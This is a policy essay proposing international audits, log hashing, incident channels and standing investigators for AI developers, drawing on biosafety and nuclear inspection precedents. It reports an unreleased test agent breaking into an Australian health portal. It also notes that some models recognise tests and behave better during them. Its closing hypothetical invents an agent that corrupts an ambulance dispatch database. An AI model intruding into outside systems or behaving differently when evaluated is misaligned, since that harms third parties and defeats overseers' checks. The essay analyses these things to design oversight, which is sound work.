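OpenAI evidently kept extensive logs, since it found the Australian break-in by searching records of billions of test and training runs. But outsiders had to rely on its reading of them, which seems to have changed. Its first e-mail reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI later said the agent had obtained some, though the two statements may refer to different things. If OpenAI had lodged hashes of its logs in June, Australian investigators could have asked for the logs and confirmed that nobody had edited them since. The hashes would not have shown whether the logs were complete to begin with.

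Governments and developers should also agree on access while relations are calm. Russia admitted WHO's inspectors to Koltsovo in 2023, during a war, under a mandate dating from 2007. WHO proposed audits to China only after the accusations had begun, and China turned them down. Britain's AI Security Institute still depends on voluntary access.

An access agreement has to state which records inspectors may read, whom they may interview and what the developer may redact. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance that could serve as a starting point. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system, using limited private information. More extensive audits last months and cover the company's general practices, using internal documents and interviews with staff from several departments. The highest level is continuous checking, thorough enough to catch a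 company that is deceiving its auditors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that *Frontier AI Auditing* itself acknowledges this level is not yet feasible. An audit of several months would probably be enough to judge competence, since it only has to find bad habits and neglected maintenance.

Each side should be open to inspection under the same rules. The smallpox inspections apply to both rivals, and both still accept them. Russia had no laboratory of its own at stake in the Tbilisi visit and sent nobody. In AI, American officials can test Chinese models far more easily than Chinese officials can test American ones.

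It is hard to imagine Chinese government engineers inspecting OpenAI. A more plausible team would come from third countries, with an observer from the rival state who leaves the room when the inspectors confer, as Vector's staff did in Atlanta. The US and Russia once went further and inspected each other's sites under their START treaties on nuclear weapons, sometimes at short notice (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

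The scope of an inspection should depend on the hazard. In Wuhan, inspectors guided by the label "BSL-4" would have missed most of the coronavirus work, and in Beijing staff caught SARS in an ordinary laboratory. In Atlanta, inspectors follow the smallpox virus itself, from the freezers to the isolation hospital. Labels can be misleading in AI too. The agent that entered the Australian portal was unreleased and was looking up health spending, so a scheme limited to released models or to cyber-security tests would have missed it.

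A scheme based on computing power might also miss some dangerous systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. That would cover the training of a frontier model, but a single agent can do damage with far less computing power. A better rule for this hazard would cover any system that can break into computers and is connected to the live internet, whatever the developer is using it for. Developers would have to judge which systems qualify, so inspectors would need to see some of the systems that developers had left out.

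Governments also need a private channel for raising doubts with each other. The American diplomats could only send a cable home about the staff shortage in Wuhan, whereas CDC had to answer WHO's inspectors about its hose couplings.

The US and China have taken a step in this direction. On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Six days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House describes its subject as "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers, while the Chinese government describes it as AI (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the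 channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

Even with those details settled, a channel for incidents would not help a government that merely doubts whether a foreign developer can confine its agents. The commission set up by the first START treaty is a better model. Its diplomats, officers and technical experts met in confidence several times a year, and Wasil and colleagues record that it helped resolve disputes over compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger tool, a "challenge inspection" that a member cannot refuse. But requesting one amounts to an open accusation, so it is poorly suited to lesser concerns such as a staff shortage.

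Finally, investigators should be appointed before an incident occurs. Singapore's panel was at work within a week, whereas the foreign members of the joint COVID-19 study reached Wuhan more than a year after the outbreak began. Investigators also need a right of access, because China refused SAGO the records even though SAGO is a standing panel. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a multilateral body that would set safety standards and audit developers when governments dispute their compliance. Governments could set up a list of engineers from several countries much sooner, with terms of reference ready. They could also bar anyone on the list from investigating their own employer, a rule the joint study in Wuhan lacked.

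### How published proposals compare

The proposals closest to these requirements come from work on confidence-building. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop that OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley held that year. The participants suggested crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published descriptions of models, labels for AI-generated content, joint exercises, and shared tests and data. Hotlines and incident reports would provide part of the private channel, but the list includes no investigator and no right to check whether a report is true. The measures are attractive because governments could start with something small and voluntary, which may be all that rivals will accept.

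*Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) recommends a nuclear precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) system through which governments send each other urgent notices of nuclear accidents and ask for help. It had more than 1,000 registered users from over 150 countries. With a similar system for AI, OpenAI or the US government would have known exactly whom to tell in Australia, and the notice would not have gone to a public inbox. However, OpenAI would not have discovered the break-in any sooner.

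Proposals for verification mostly address a different problem, which is how one state could check that another was obeying a limit on AI, even if the other was determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of checks: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The first three might let inspectors learn which models a data centre had trained, but not whether anyone responds to its alarms at night.

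Governments could use interviews and whistleblowers to judge competence. Baker and colleagues think states could introduce these methods with relatively little preparation, while cheats could probably get round checks that rely on chips and devices until researchers make substantial progress. Governments can therefore start before the hardest technical problems are solved.

### Where the comparison with laboratories breaks down

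An inspector can measure the air pressure in a BSL-4 laboratory or test a filter for leaks, but nobody has an equivalent test for the safety of an AI model. Wallin and Reddie describe how hard it is to turn a broad goal, such as compliance with international law, into rules precise enough to test. Baker and colleagues accept that a state could confirm a model's score on a test and still not know whether the score reflects the real risk.

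This difference is serious but easy to exaggerate. Procedural errors caused most of the known laboratory infections, and an air-pressure gauge doesn't measure such errors. Inspectors can find out whether an AI developer disconnected its test systems from the internet, searched its logs and corrected the last fault, but they can't conclude from this that the model is safe.

Speed is a bigger problem, because AI companies replace their models within months and may alter them in weeks, which would make WHO's two-year interval useless. Nuclear inspectors can base their timetable on "breakout time", the time a state would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one weapon. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI, because new abilities appear unpredictably, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explain in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Inspections would have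 to follow events, such as the first internal use of a new model, or some inspectors would have to stay on site. A company's habits probably change more slowly than its models, so a yearly audit of how it handles mistakes could still help.

Governments run most BSL-4 laboratories, while private companies develop the leading AI models. A government can't promise foreign inspectors access to a company unless it has the legal power to compel that access. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can obtain this power, since its inspectors visit private chemical plants. But the US rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect its drug companies, and AI companies are now more valuable and at least as secretive.

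Some of that secrecy is justified. A visitor who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas a copied maintenance record for a laboratory filter can't be used to start an outbreak. Researchers have proposed technical answers, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a statement about its model is true without revealing anything else. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledge that these proofs require too much computing to be practical for most purposes. Wallin and Reddie see hope in the fact that companies already publish safety methods while guarding the methods that make models more capable. But the two can't always be separated, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. An incident log is less sensitive, and it is what a foreign government most needs to judge competence.

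Software is also very easy to copy. WHO knows which two sites hold smallpox virus, apart from occasional forgotten vials, but a model with public weights could be running anywhere. Inspecting one developer therefore reveals little about what other people are doing with copies of its models. A state might also put secret computers where inspectors would not think to look. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide them under the sea.

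Investigators would also have less physical evidence. Preserved tissue helped expose the Soviet lie about Sverdlovsk, but computations leave no physical trace on a chip. The best independent evidence would usually be on the victim's servers. But an investigator can keep an exact copy of the model involved in an accident and run it again years later, whereas the animals at the Huanan market were gone within days.

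### Whether rivalry would defeat any scheme

Many people doubt that the US and China would ever accept such arrangements. In 2025 JD Vance, the US vice-president, said he did not know whether the US would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars evading checks. Existing agreements have also broken down. Russia halted inspections under New START, the last of the START treaties, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust and competition among the obstacles to the AI alert system the US proposed.

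These are good reasons to doubt an agreement to limit AI, because a country that cheated could gain a large lead. Competence assurance doesn't require anyone to slow down. A country gains little by hiding that one of its companies left a test connected to the internet, though it might gain a good deal by hiding the model being tested. The scheme would therefore depend on whether inspectors could study an accident without learning how the developer built the model, and no two rivals have tried this yet.

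Some evidence suggests that rivals can keep up modest technical arrangements when relations are bad. WHO still inspects Koltsovo. After suspending New START, Russia promised to keep notifying the US of missile launches under a 1988 agreement, as Wallin and Reddie point out. Bessent proposed the alert system in the same month that Trump was resisting calls to slow AI down because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up. On this record, a hotline and an exchange of incident reports seem achievable. Placing foreign inspectors inside the most advanced AI companies would require much more trust than the US and China have shown so far.

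### Whether a clean report would give false comfort

A favourable inspection could make other governments careless, and inspectors do not find everything. WHO's smallpox inspectors had no way to find the vials forgotten on another American campus. Nuclear inspectors missed Iran's secret programme until an exiled opposition group revealed it in 2002. AI poses a further difficulty because some models can recognise a test and behave better during it.

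Inspectors can reduce this danger by describing exactly what they examined and grading each fault, as WHO does, instead of issuing a simple pass. An AI report should also list the models it covers and expire when the company replaces them. Governments would still have to protect their hospitals and ministries as if there had been no inspection. But the objection applies even more strongly now, when a foreign government often has only the company's own assurance.

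### A hypothetical accident

This example is invented, though its timings draw on the Australian case. A developer in country A accidentally leaves an unreleased agent connected to the internet while testing it. The agent breaks into a company that runs ambulance dispatch in country B and corrupts its database. For two days, dispatchers in four cities work with telephones and paper, and several patients die waiting. The two countries are rivals, and nobody in country A knows what has happened.

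If A and B have no arrangements in place, engineers in B trace the intrusion to a data centre in A on the first day, and ministers have to guess whether it was a crime, an accident or an attack by A's intelligence service. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the lack of shared criteria for incidents leaves room for this kind of misreading. A's embassy denies everything, though it has no information about what happened. By evening, a politician in B has called the deaths an act of war.

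With the arrangements in place, B's duty officer sends the times and network addresses to a named counterpart in A, who orders every developer covered by the scheme to search its logs within 24 hours. B still puts its security services on alert, as it should, because A could be lying. But B's prime minister can tell the public that an agreed inquiry has begun.

If the developer in A were as slow as OpenAI was, A's government would spend the whole first month denying responsibility in good faith. B would expel diplomats, and A would probably accuse B of breaking into the data centre to plant evidence.

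Under the scheme, the developer finds the run in a couple of days because it knows which minutes to search. The investigators, whom both governments approved the year before, compare the logs with the hashes stored abroad and with copies of the damaged servers. Within a month they report that the agent came from the developer's test and that they have found no sign of government orders. They also disclose that inspectors had noticed the company's poor control of internet connections the previous spring and given it six months to fix the problem. The company is humiliated, but people in B can see that the fault was ordinary and predated the accident.

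Without the scheme, the developer publishes its own account in the fourth month. Experts in B find inconsistencies and demand the logs. A refuses, citing trade secrets and B's threats, and says B should open its own military AI laboratory first if it wants an inspection. By the end of the first year, some of the engineers have left, the company has deleted the model, and both governments have found the dispute politically useful at home.

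With the scheme in place, the families still want compensation, and the opposition in B argues that the inspectors should have shut the test down. Inspectors return to check that the developer has corrected the fault. They also inspect developers in B on the same terms and find two with similar problems, which makes it harder for B to describe the accident as typical of A. The two governments argue about money for most of the year and then settle.

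The arrangements would help much less if A's intelligence service had sent the agent, because the service would have kept the run out of the lodged logs. They would also work poorly if a thief had stolen the model and run it elsewhere, because the developer's honest report that it had found nothing would look just like a lie. And if thousands of people had died, B might have retaliated on the first evening, before anyone had checked the logs.
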